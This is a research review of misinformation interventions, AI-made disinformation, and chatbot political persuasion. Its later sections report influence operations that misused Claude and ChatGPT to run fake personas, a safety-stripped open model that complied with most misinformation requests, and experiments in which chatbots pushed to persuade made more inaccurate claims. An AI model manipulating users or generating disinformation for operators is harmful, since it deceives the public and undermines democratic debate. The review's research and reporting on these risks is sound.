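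Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong two posts on an imitation Facebook page, then asked them to rate true and false claims. One group saw tips for spotting fake news, another saw tips for spotting political bias, and others saw fact-checks or news coverage of misinformation.

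Hoes and colleagues stress that most of these measures made people more skeptical of true claims, but the tips had more mixed results. The fake news tips did not significantly raise skepticism of true claims in the United States or Poland. They lowered Americans' belief in false claims by 0.14 points, less than half the effect of the fact-checks, and did not significantly change Poles' belief in them. The bias tips raised skepticism in both countries without significantly lowering belief in false claims. Neither kind of tip improved discernment, and none of the measures had a significant effect in Hong Kong.

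The experiment was too small to be conclusive. It had about 290 people in each group in each country, so it would often miss an effect as small as the one Guess, Lerner and colleagues found for the Facebook tips. More than a third of participants also failed a check on whether they had noticed what the posts emphasized.

The worry that training could put people off true news is still reasonable, because the possible gain is limited. *How Effective Are Interventions Against Misinformation?* points out that people see little misinformation, that interest in news is falling, and that more people are avoiding news altogether. A course that leads someone to give up on news leaves them less well informed, even if they also believe fewer false stories.

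### Prebunking videos as advertisements

Platforms and researchers can show short lessons to very large numbers of people as advertisements. In a 2022 trial on YouTube, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues paid to show users 90-second videos about manipulation techniques such as emotional language. Users who had seen a video were about 5 percent better at recognizing the technique in a follow-up survey. YouTube did not share behavioral data, so the researchers could not test whether people watched fewer misleading videos afterwards.

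Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, tested a 30-second video about emotional manipulation on Twitter, where they could measure behavior but had very little control over who saw it. They listed 967,640 accounts that followed people whose tweets other users had flagged as misleading, then bought advertisements to show half of these accounts the video and the other half a video about how children learn. They found no meaningful change in what people posted or retweeted. In the pilot study, for example, 0.47 percent of the links posted by each group led to unreliable sites.

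The researchers don't consider this evidence that the video fails, because few people on the list saw it. For privacy reasons, Twitter showed the advertisements to only about 30 percent of the accounts on the list and filled the rest of the audience with similar users. Only about a quarter of the intended viewers received the video, so at most 7.5 percent of the people in the analysis had seen it. If the video had cut sharing of unreliable links by 5 percent among its viewers, sharing across the whole group would have fallen by less than 0.4 percent.

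Roozenbeek and colleagues also found that the results depended on how many hours they compared before and after the campaign began. Dropping a few hours changed which effects were statistically significant, and sometimes reversed them. They warn that other field trials may have mistaken noise for success by choosing a convenient period.

### Reminders to think about accuracy

An accuracy prompt is a short reminder to consider whether something is true before sharing it. Prompts teach little, but they are the measure researchers have tested best on real platforms, and their effects show whether people have skills they fail to use. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin and Pennycook, 2024) reports two sets of trials conducted with researchers at Meta and several universities.

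Meta's team ran a trial in January and February 2023 with 33 million American Facebook users. Over three weeks, Facebook showed a randomly chosen half of them prompts in place of an average of 3.2 ordinary advertisements. Some saw an image with tips for thinking critically before sharing, some saw a nine-second video encouraging them to check for accuracy, and others saw a random choice of messages. Meta counted a post as misinformation if fact-checkers, a panel of users or its own software had flagged it, so the trial did not depend on ratings of whole websites.

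In the hour after the first prompt, the proportion of people who shared misinformation was 1.8 percent lower in the treated group. Only 6.5 percent of the users had shared any in the week before the trial. The reduction among them was 2.6 percent, and there was no significant effect among everyone else. The tips image lowered sharing by 1.0 percent and the video by 3.4 percent, although the difference between the two could easily be due to chance. Over the three weeks, the researchers could not detect any effect.

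Lin and Pennycook conclude that a lasting reduction would take more frequent reminders. The earlier Twitter trials, which academics ran between October 2021 and April 2022, were much more intensive. Users assigned to the campaign saw an average of about three prompts a day for at least eight days, and the researchers used 50 different videos to keep people from learning to ignore them. Three trials covered 75,763 active users who had recently shared links to low-quality sites, claims about the "deep state", or hashtags from a Canadian protest against vaccine mandates. Those assigned to see prompts shared 3.7 percent less of this content than the control group. About 40 percent of them never saw a prompt, and those who did shared an estimated 6.3 percent less.

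In a fourth trial, with 81,290 people who had last shared low-quality content longer ago, the prompts had no significant effect. Across all four trials, the average reduction was 0.8 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. People who received prompts shared about as much other content as before, so the prompts don't seem to have made them generally reluctant to share. But the fraction of people's tweets that were low-quality didn't change significantly either.

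Supporters argue that a small drop in sharing can have a larger total effect, because each share prevented also prevents its later reshares. The trials probably make the effect look smaller than it is, because rough ratings of sites and posts blur differences, and because people in the control group may have seen less misinformation when their treated friends shared less. However, Roozenbeek and colleagues' warning about short periods applies to the Facebook figure, which covers a single hour, and applies less to the Twitter figure, which covers whole campaigns.

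### Kenya and Nigeria

Nearly all of this research comes from rich countries. An exception is *Battling the Coronavirus 'Infodemic' Among Social Media Users in Kenya and Nigeria* (Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey, 2022), an experiment run through a Facebook Messenger chatbot with 15,292 people recruited by Facebook advertisements. Participants saw true and false posts about COVID-19 cures and said whether they would share each one. The researchers tried 40 combinations of measures on 4,761 people, using an algorithm that gradually assigned more people to the combinations that were working, and then tested the most promising on 10,531 new participants.

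People in the control group were willing to share 46.6 percent of the false posts and 67.9 percent of the true ones. An accuracy prompt reduced willingness to share false posts by 2.3 percentage points, a relative drop of 4.9 percent, without reducing it for true posts. The Facebook tips reduced willingness to share false posts by 2.0 points, a similar effect that was not quite statistically significant. Fact-check labels and links to related articles, which platforms have often used, had no measurable effect on sharing.

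The two successful measures seem to suit different people. Offer-Westort and colleagues used the first stage to develop a rule for who would do better with tips and who with a prompt, then applied it to the new participants. The rule recommended tips for 21 percent of them, who shared 49 percent of false posts after reading tips and 55.5 percent after a prompt. This group was less familiar with digital technology, slightly older, and more likely to support the governing party. Giving everyone the recommended measure would have reduced sharing of false posts by 7 percent. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, but the result makes sense, because a reminder helps people who can judge a post but forget to, while people with less experience need to learn what to look for.

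Participants knew they were in a study and only stated what they would share, so the real effects are probably smaller. In the Twitter and Facebook trials, effects on actual sharing were smaller than the 9 to 10 percent reductions that Lin and Pennycook report from survey experiments.

### Four months of lessons in Bihar

The strongest evidence for training comes from a long course rather than an advertisement. In *Countering Misinformation Early*, Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025) worked with a state government agency in Bihar, one of India's poorest states, on an experiment with 13,500 schoolchildren in 583 villages. The treated children took a four-month course that taught them to judge health information and tried to make it normal to check claims.

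Afterwards, these children were better than the control group at telling true from false health information. They relied more on science and less on unreliable news sources, and changed some of their health preferences. The estimates include every child assigned to the course, whether or not they attended, so they come closer to the effect of a real school program than results for only the most diligent pupils would.

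Four months after the course, the children still did better. They had also improved at judging political news, which the course did not cover, and their parents had become better at telling true from false. The parents' improvement matters because it suggests that the children took the lessons home, and because parents had less reason than pupils to give answers a teacher would like. However, the researchers measured all this with surveys and did not observe what the children or their parents read or shared online.

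Shorter training in the same country was much less effective. Badrinathan's *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* tested an hour of in-person training around the 2019 election in an experiment with 1,224 people in Bihar, some of whom received no training. On average, the training did not improve people's ability to recognize misinformation. Age may explain part of the difference, since the later course taught children, who may be more willing to learn. But the Uttar Pradesh trial of the Facebook tips also failed, which suggests that people with little schooling and little internet experience need much more than an hour of training.

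### How quickly the effects fade

Most short measures stop working within days or weeks, as the table shows.

| What people received | What researchers found later |
|---|---|
| Accuracy prompts on Facebook | Less sharing of misinformation for an hour, no detectable effect over three weeks (Lin and Pennycook) |
| Tips and fact-checks in the United States | All effects gone after one week (Hoes and colleagues) |
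| Lateral reading or online search in Germany | No measurable advantage after two weeks |
| Facebook tips in the United States | More than half of the effect gone after about three weeks |
| Four-month school course in Bihar | Still better after four months (Amar and colleagues) |

The evidence on prebunking videos conflicts. Roozenbeek and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the effect of their emotional manipulation video wore off within 48 hours. But Rakoen Maertens and colleagues, in a 2025 article in *Nature Communications*, reported five experiments with 11,759 participants in which texts and videos could remain effective for a month, while games lost their effect faster. They think people lose the benefit mostly because they forget the lesson. In their experiments, booster sessions that refreshed people's memory strengthened the fading effects.

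Boosters therefore seem to work when people take part in them, but outside a study someone has to keep delivering them. The Twitter trials are the best evidence that this is possible. The effect of the prompts did not shrink during campaigns of 8 to 22 days, although the trials did not show that it continued after the prompts stopped. Prompts remind people more than they teach them, so a platform would have to keep showing them.

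### Whether training reaches the people who share most

The effect of training on heavy sharers matters more for the spread of misinformation than its average effect, because training can prevent little sharing by people who share only one false story a year.

Gizem Ceylan, Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood argued in *PNAS* in 2023 that people who share a lot often do so by habit. In experiments with 2,476 participants, the 15 percent with the strongest news-sharing habits accounted for 30 to 40 percent of the false news shared. They also shared posts that conflicted with their own political views, which suggests that they were not mainly trying to help their side. The researchers argue that platforms build the habit by rewarding posts that attract attention, until seeing a post is enough to make people share it without considering the consequences.

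If Ceylan and colleagues are right, teaching people how to judge a story will do little for habitual sharers, because they don't stop to judge. The researchers found that rewarding people for sharing accurate information could make it a habit, so they recommend changing the platforms. Their participants were much less extreme than the heavy sharers on Twitter. An experiment that shows everyone a similar set of headlines cannot reproduce the difference between a person who posts once a month and one who posts all day.

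Other researchers think that politics matters more than habit. Roozenbeek and colleagues cite a study by Mathias Osmundsen and others, which found that most people who share misinformation have partisan motives and few share it out of ignorance. Like habit, partisan motives give reason to doubt that training works, since a person who wants to hurt the other party doesn't need help recognizing a false story.

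Roozenbeek and colleagues describe four conditions for a lesson to stop someone from sharing misinformation. The person must have no strong motive for sharing it, be willing to take the lesson, pay attention to it, and then see a false story before the lesson wears off. If half of the remaining people met each condition in turn, the lesson could affect only one in 16 of those who would otherwise share misinformation.

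The trials give some direct evidence on whether heavier sharers respond:

- **Volume.** In the Twitter trials, Lin and Pennycook found no significant link between how much low-quality content people had shared before and how much the prompts affected them. The estimate pointed toward a weaker effect on heavier sharers, however, and the trials may have been too small to confirm it.
- **Age.** On Facebook, the prompts worked about as well for people over 65 as for younger people. This is encouraging because the heavy sharers of 2020 were older than most users.
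- **Party.** In *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*, two teams that had disagreed about whether prompts work for Republicans analyzed 21 experiments with 27,828 participants together. Prompts improved the quality of what Republicans were willing to share in all 70 of their statistical models. In half of the models the effect was significantly larger for Democrats, and the teams did not agree on how to interpret this.
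- **Strong partisans.** In Badrinathan's trial, supporters of India's governing party became worse at recognizing false stories that favored their party after the training.

The results for party and age make it unlikely that training simply fails on older people and conservatives. But none of these studies measured its effect on heavy sharers separately. Ordinary Twitter users who had recently shared misinformation shared about 4 percent less of it during an intensive campaign. Heavy sharers would probably have to respond much more strongly for training to noticeably reduce the total.

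Lin and Pennycook conclude that platforms should aim prompts at people who have recently shared misinformation, or show the prompts at times such as elections and disasters. Targeting recent sharers is a high-risk strategy in Rose's sense, although a mild one, because it does not restrict what anyone can post. It would also require the same records of past sharing that a platform would use to suspend accounts.

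Supporters of training can reasonably object that sharing is the wrong measure of whether it works. Roozenbeek and colleagues note that people share only a small fraction of what they see, so a lesson may help many readers disbelieve or ignore a false story without changing any measure of sharing. If so, trials like those on Twitter miss the main benefit. That benefit is hard to show in daily life, because platforms record what people share but not what they believe.

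### Cost and public programs

Advertisements are cheap per person reached. Roozenbeek and colleagues spent $15,563 on their Twitter campaigns and got 140,892 video views, or about 11 cents per view. If the YouTube result means that five more viewers in every 100 recognized a technique, then at that price, teaching one more person to recognize it costs about $2.20, and the effect may last only a few days.

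Each display of a Twitter advertisement cost about six cents, whether or not the person watched, so showing someone three a day for a year would cost about $70 at the same price. The Twitter trials showed advertisements about that often and had effects of a few percent. A platform could show the prompts itself at almost no cost, but it would give up advertising space, and most platforms have recently been reducing their measures against misinformation.

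School courses take more of teachers' time, but governments already pay for schools, and the Bihar results suggest that the benefits last longer. Several American states have passed media literacy laws since the 2020 report, which found few requirements. Illinois has required public high schools to teach a unit on media literacy since the 2022–23 school year. A 2023 New Jersey law covers pupils from kindergarten through high school. A California law of the same year adds media literacy to the state's curriculum guidelines, but only as the state revises them for each subject. In November 2025 the British government announced that primary schools in England would have to teach citizenship, including media literacy. The new curriculum is planned to begin in September 2028.

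Whether such programs match the Bihar results will depend on what they teach and for how long. A single unit in one school year is much less than Bihar's four months of lessons. Schoenberger reports in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* that a follow-up study in Brazilian public schools will compare two ways of teaching media literacy to find out why some programs work. She also reports two concerns about copying the Bihar course. Politicians who benefit from misinformation may not want schools to teach pupils to recognize it, and nobody has yet found a way to give the same lessons to adults who have left school.

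## Whether AI-made disinformation still depends on heavy sharers

The case for acting on heavy sharers is based on links that people posted, mostly by hand, between 2016 and 2021. AI-made disinformation also reaches people through networks of fake accounts, websites, paid advertisements and chatbots, some of which work without anyone sharing anything.

### AI-made posts on X

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, looked for AI-made content in 24.7 million tweets about the US presidential election, posted by 3.1 million users between July and September 2024. They judged 1.4 percent of the tweets and 12 percent of the images to be AI-made. Of the users who shared any AI-written tweets, 3 percent shared 80 percent of them. Of the users who shared any AI-made images, 10 percent shared 80 percent of them.

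AI-made content was about as concentrated as fake news when both are measured as a percentage of all users. About 0.17 percent of all 3.1 million users shared 80 percent of the AI-written tweets, and 0.28 percent shared 80 percent of the AI-made images, compared with 0.3 percent for fake news links in the 2020 voter panel. The researchers conclude that AI-made content is less concentrated than fake news was in 2016, when 0.1 percent of users shared about 80 percent of it. But the 2016 figure is a percentage of everyone in the panel, including people who shared no fake news, while the 3 and 10 percent are percentages of only the users who shared AI-made content.

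The result depends on how well the researchers could recognize AI-made content. For text, they had models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta imitate human tweets about the 2020 election, written before ChatGPT existed, and trained a smaller language model to tell the imitations from the human tweets. For images, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether each one was AI-generated. Both methods had an F1 score of 0.96 on test sets in which half the items were AI-made. A detector that missed 4 percent of the AI-made items and wrongly flagged 4 percent of the human ones would get that score.

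False alarms distort the results more on X, where most items are human-made. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 4 percent of human-made images, about three in ten of the images it flagged would be human-made. The text detector's false alarm rate must have been below 4 percent, because it flagged only 1.4 percent of tweets. But even a 1 percent rate would mean that people wrote about seven in ten of the flagged tweets. The detector could also have missed many AI-written tweets, as the detectors in Dash and colleagues' paraphrasing study did. If false alarms fell at random on ordinary users, they would make AI-made content look less concentrated than it is.

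AI-made content is also not always disinformation. In a count of people who post it, those who ask ChatGPT to polish a tweet or share a picture of a candidate riding a lion are counted the same way as propagandists.

Chen, Ye and colleagues also used the h-index to identify the 303 accounts whose AI-made posts most reliably drew retweets. These accounts were more likely to show signs of automation than others sharing AI-made content, although the bot-detection tool worked only on accounts created before May 2023. Automated accounts would be easier to remove than the heavy sharers of 2020, who were nearly all human, but X had suspended only 10 of the 303. Among those that spread images, 83 percent paid for X Premium, a subscription that gives an account priority in replies and searches.

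### Misleading AI-made posts that people noticed

Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, collected 82,076 posts that X users had identified as misleading and that had received a Community Note rated helpful between January 2023 and January 2025. They used a language model to find which notes mentioned AI, and it classified 6,024 of the posts, or 7.3 percent, as AI-made. Human coders who checked a sample mostly agreed with it.

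The AI-made posts tended to come from smaller and newer accounts than other misleading posts. Those accounts had 596,000 followers on average, compared with 882,000 for the others. Both averages are probably high because of a few enormous accounts. After the researchers allowed for account size, topic and other differences, the AI-made posts received about 16 percent more reposts than other misleading posts.

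About 4,200 users published AI-made posts, averaging 1.44 each. Since each published at least one, the most prolific tenth can have published at most 38 percent of the total. Chen, Ye and colleagues found that the most prolific tenth of people who shared AI-made images accounted for 80 percent of shares.

The two results are compatible because the researchers counted different things. Chen, Ye and colleagues counted every election tweet they judged AI-made, including harmless ones and ones few people saw. Drolsbach and colleagues counted only misleading posts that enough people noticed for a note to appear. Someone who posts 500 AI-made images, one of which gets a note, is a heavy sharer in the first study but has only one post in the second. X also recommends posts by strangers, so one striking image from an account with few followers can spread widely.

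Suspending the heaviest sharers of AI-made content would therefore remove most of it, but probably much less of the misleading content that spreads furthest. Drolsbach and colleagues likewise advise platforms not to rely on account size when deciding what to check.

But more reposts do not necessarily mean more harm, because people may have shared many of the AI-made posts as jokes. Nearly a fifth of these posts were about entertainment, and a language model rated 77 percent of them as hard to believe, compared with 62 percent of the others. Both datasets end by January 2025, so they predate the models that operators use now.

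### Many accounts, one operator

Ranking accounts by what they post works against an operator only if the operator uses a few accounts. The average heavy sharer in the 2020 voter panel posted 2.8 fake news links a day, or about 20 a week. An operator with 1,000 accounts, each posting one false story a week, would post as many as 50 of these heavy sharers combined. But each account would look like an ordinary user who occasionally shares something false, and none would come near a limit of 50 retweets a day.

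Before generative AI, operators running many fake accounts had to hire many writers or post the same text repeatedly. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that one operator could now run thousands of AI personas that remember their own history and vary their tone. Because these accounts agree while appearing independent, they can also make a fringe opinion seem widely shared.

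Investigators find such networks by looking for accounts whose behavior is too similar to be a coincidence. The accounts may post the same links within minutes of each other, reuse the same images, or go quiet at the same hours. The platform can then treat the whole group as one actor. In the example, 1,000 light sharers become one operator posting 1,000 false stories a week, far more than any individual in the voter panel. This extends the strategy of acting on heavy sharers by ranking operators instead of accounts.

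The method also avoids some of the objections to removing heavy sharers, because the platform has to decide only whether the accounts are what they pretend to be, not whether a post is true. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia (2026), in *Beyond Spam Bots*, a report for NATO's strategic communications center in Riga, recommend prioritizing the detection of coordination over content moderation.

However, AI also makes coordination harder to detect. Schroeder and colleagues note that AI-run accounts can use different slang and post at irregular hours, which removes the similarities that older detectors relied on. Genuine movements also post in bursts, so a strict detector would flag protesters who all post the same slogan on the same evening. Schroeder and colleagues expect a continuing arms race and aim mainly to make manipulation more expensive. They add that platforms have a reason not to search hard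 for fake accounts, which inflate the activity figures that bring in advertising revenue.

Platforms could also require people to prove they are human before they post. This would stop many bots, but millions of people have no identity documents, and dissidents in authoritarian countries need to stay anonymous. Schroeder and colleagues suggest letting verified people post under a pseudonym and rechecking them periodically, because operators can hijack verified accounts.

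### What operators have done with AI

Investigators have found networks that partly fit this description. Candid.Technology's *Anthropic's Claude AI exploited to for hundreds of fake political personas* describes a commercial service that used Claude to run more than 100 personas on Facebook and X. The personas interacted with thousands of real accounts and promoted the political views of paying clients.

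Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to WDBO, an American radio station, nine were influence operations, from places including Russia, Iran, Turkey and Africa. Some groups created hundreds of accounts that looked like ordinary people's and had them promote the same political view over a single week.

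A 2026 New York Times investigation, summarized in the Jerusalem Post's *NYT*, found that groups in China, Iran and Israel had run thousands of autonomous bots. These may be the closest thing yet to a swarm. The definition in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* excludes ordinary botnets and human-led campaigns that use AI to write posts.

AI companies can sometimes catch an operation before it has posted anything, because the operators prepare their material with the company's model. Defenders can then act without targeting heavy sharers or teaching the public media literacy. But the groups in the New York Times investigation used open-source models, which people can run on their own computers without any company seeing what they do. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia tested how often eight models produced misinformation on request. Claude Sonnet 4 complied with 6 percent of the prompts,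 and an open model with its safety training removed complied with 80 percent. Developers have since replaced most of the models tested, but operators can still choose whichever model refuses least.

Most of the operations with published audience figures reached few people. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake think tank, the International Burke Institute, which published an index of countries' "sovereignty" that favored Russia. The operators used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the institute on five platforms and replies to real people on Substack. Most of the posts got few views, but the operation's Telegram channels had roughly 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

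OpenAI (2025) had earlier described a Russian operation that combined several AI tools to make short videos. Its main X account aimed at Africa had 172 followers. In another case, linked to China, OpenAI found activity on only one platform and no evidence that it had reached a wider audience.

Some operators have responded by trying to win over people who already have an audience. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes a China-linked group that invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer to keep criticizing the United States. The group also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage its accounts on several platforms. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026) describes an Iranian operation that planted articles under the names of fake journalists and posted comments in bulk. A published article or a friendly influencer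 brings readers that a new account doesn't have.

### Websites and paid advertisements

DC Weekly shows how much a website can still depend on human sharers. AI raised its output, but the story about Zelenskyy's yachts spread because people repeated it on social media. Acting on heavy sharers seems most useful against websites, because a platform can easily count links to a site and see who posts them most.

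An operator can get around site ratings by opening a new site under another name, which no rating company will have assessed yet. Filling a site with plausible articles now costs very little, with or without AI. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the Burke Institute's site and found that the operators had copied 34 of them from elsewhere, sometimes crediting the wrong scholar.

Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which publishes the same articles on hundreds of domains that few people visit. They think the articles are mainly meant for the software that collects text from the web to train language models. If a chatbot later repeats a claim from these articles to a user, no account has shared it, so a platform has no account to remove.

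Paid advertisements can spread disinformation without heavy sharers. An advertiser pays a platform to show a message to a chosen number of people, so an account that has posted only once can reach millions. Removing heavy sharers would not prevent this, but the platform knows who paid and can review an advertisement before anyone sees it.

Rules for political advertisements need to distinguish AI use from deception. A campaign that uses AI to generate a picture of a busy factory, instead of buying a stock photograph, misleads nobody about anything important. A campaign that generates a video of an opponent confessing to a crime may badly mislead viewers. A human editor can also change the meaning of a real speech by cutting it, without using AI. A rule that only requires labels on AI-made material would treat the factory picture and the fake confession alike and miss the edited speech. Counts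 of AI-made advertisements therefore show how widely campaigns use the technology, but are a poor measure of deception.

### Chatbots and the cost of finding listeners

The cost study by Chen, Kalla and colleagues has since appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*. Its published estimate, as reported in Hedrih's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (2026), is $48 to $75 per persuaded voter for a chatbot, compared with $100 for usual campaign methods. Each figure is the cost of getting one person to see the message, divided by the chance that the message changes their opinion.

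To estimate the cost of persuading someone by usual methods, Chen, Kalla and colleagues assumed that a YouTube advertisement viewers can't skip costs $50 per 1,000 views, or 5 cents a view. In their first experiment, a campaign video raised support for a policy by about 5 percentage points, measured a month later, but participants had to watch it and knew they should pay attention. The researchers asked 12 experts how much of this effect would remain in real life and used the lowest answer, 1 percent. Each view would then have a 0.05 percent chance of persuading someone, so persuading one person would cost $100 ($0.05 ÷ 0.0005).

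The researchers bought ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk with a chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, or $3.68 each including about 5 cents to run the model. Assuming each conversation had the same 5-point effect as in the experiment, that is about $74 per person persuaded ($3.68 ÷ 0.05). They also tried offering people a dollar to talk and recruiting them through Prolific, a paid-survey website.

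| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed effect | Cost per persuaded voter | Estimated limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 | 21,000 voters from a month's campaign |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 | Not estimated |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement with $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 | 57,000 voters if half of US adults saw the advertisement |
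| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 | 5,500 voters |

The comparison favors chatbots because it assumes that advertisements lose 99 percent of their effect outside the experiment and that chatbots lose none. The researchers acknowledge this and note that people recruited through Meta engaged less than those from Prolific. The median expert thought that 14 percent of an advertisement's effect would remain. At that rate, a YouTube advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than with any of the chatbots.

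The chatbot's reach is limited because so few people accept the invitation to talk. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement with the reward, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If 5 percent of those 73 changed their minds, the advertisement would persuade about 440 voters for every million people who saw it. The YouTube advertisement would persuade slightly more, 500 per million, even though a conversation is a hundred times as persuasive as a view in this calculation.

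*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that chatbots from 2025 were more persuasive than campaign advertisements, by about half on the immigration question. If that advantage lasted, the cost per persuaded voter would fall by a third, to between $32 and $50, but people would be no more likely to answer the invitation.

A chatbot that people already use for other purposes has a ready audience. ChatGPT and five of its competitors had an estimated 121 million daily users in March 2025. Chen, Kalla and Le warn that someone who gained control of such a system could use it for mass persuasion, since people increasingly ask chatbots about politics. That person would not need heavy sharers, advertisements or fake accounts.

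### Whether reach is the real limit

Skeptics argue that spreading false content has always been harder than producing it. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Ben Nimmo, who investigated influence operations for OpenAI, said AI helps operators write more and translate better but doesn't help with their main challenge, which is distribution. People can read only so much, and a message from an unknown account has to compete with everything else in their feeds.

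The best-known operation from before generative AI, the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, supports this view. Schroeder and colleagues cite a study of the campaign in which 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the agency's content. The study detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The small audiences in OpenAI's cases suggest that AI had not solved the problem of reaching a wide audience for those operators either. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but considers it an open question whether they change public opinion.

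One weakness in the skeptics' evidence is that AI companies can report only the operations they catch. Those may be the less careful ones, and an operator using an open-source model wouldn't appear in the reports at all. The security firm Recorded Future (2026) also disagrees with the skeptics about reach, judging that AI almost certainly helped Iran's information campaigns reach more people. This judgment is weaker evidence than view counts, but it concerns a state with far more resources than a small commercial operator.

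AI can also reduce the work of distributing disinformation. A new account has no followers, but it can reach a popular author's audience by replying to their posts, as the Burke Institute's operators did on Substack. A person needs a few minutes to write each reply, while an AI-run network can write thousands a day, each fitted to the conversation, and perhaps reach many people a few at a time. The commercial service that used Claude worked partly like this. This is a plausible way to reach a large audience, but the documented results are still modest and nobody has yet shown that it works at scale.

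If reach is what limits a disinformation operation, the people who can spread its posts become more important to it as AI makes the posts easier to write. Most of Rally Forge's audience, for example, came through other users' reshares. To stop such an operation, a platform would need to remove the network and also slow down the people who reshare its posts. But those people need not be heavy sharers, since a member of Congress who repeats one false story may give it more readers than someone who posts 20 false links a week.

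Chatbots could also weaken the objection that most people trained in media literacy would rarely see disinformation, because people with no interest in political news use chatbots too.

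## Whether literacy protects people from persuasion by AI

Media literacy training can protect people who discuss politics with a chatbot only if it counters what makes the chatbot persuasive. Most training teaches people to distrust unreliable sources and emotional tricks, but the largest experiments suggest that chatbots persuade mainly by making many calm, plausible claims, most of them true.

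### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told each model which position to argue for. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation. Participants could stop after two exchanges, but conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes.

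Conversations with AI shifted opinions by 9.4 points on average. A month after talking with GPT-4o, people had kept 36 to 42 percent of the change. The table shows how much various choices added to the effect.

| What the researchers changed | Extra shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o as of March 2025 instead of August 2024, a difference in the later stages of training | 3.5 |
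| Choosing each reply with a second model trained to predict persuasion (open-source models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Using personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

Choosing replies this way raised the effect of a small open-source model that can run on a laptop from about 6 to 9 points, matching the older GPT-4o.

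Presenting facts and evidence was the most persuasive of the eight strategies tested, which included storytelling and appeals to moral values. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

Software rated 81 percent of the claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But the methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at first. These conversations averaged 22.1 claims, 29.7 percent of them inaccurate. That is more than six false claims per conversation, compared with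 about one in an average conversation.

Chatbots don't seem to persuade people through false claims. When researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, suspects that a chatbot pushed to supply more and more facts runs out of true ones, according to *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2025), a Cornell University press release.

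Hause Lin, Rand and colleagues published related experiments in *Nature* at the same time, in which chatbots argued for a candidate in a national election. Among 2,306 Americans, two months before the 2024 election, the chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and the chatbot for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. Rand told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements. In experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

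Effects were probably smaller in the United States because most Americans already had firm opinions of Trump and Harris. Petrova (2025) reports in *AI can change political opinions* that a chatbot raised skeptics' support on a less partisan question, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, by nearly 15 points. She adds that the chatbots lost more than half of their persuasive power when the researchers stopped them from using facts and evidence. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the effect remained a month later. They caution that outside an experiment, people hear many competing messages and can ignore a chatbot.

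Researchers disagree about whether AI persuades better than people do. A 2024 experiment, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, found that articles by GPT-3, an early language model, raised agreement with a propaganda claim from 24.4 to 43.5 percent, compared with 47.4 percent for the original propaganda. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found too little evidence to conclude that language models and humans differ overall in persuasiveness, but results varied widely, possibly because only some studies used conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the AI was more persuasive than its human opponents, who included elite debaters.

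### Whether personal information helps

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), people rated AI-written political messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their own ideology. They were also willing to donate slightly more to politicians who used such messages. But people may like a message that agrees with them without changing their minds, so *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats how persuasive a message seems and how far it moves opinions as separate outcomes.

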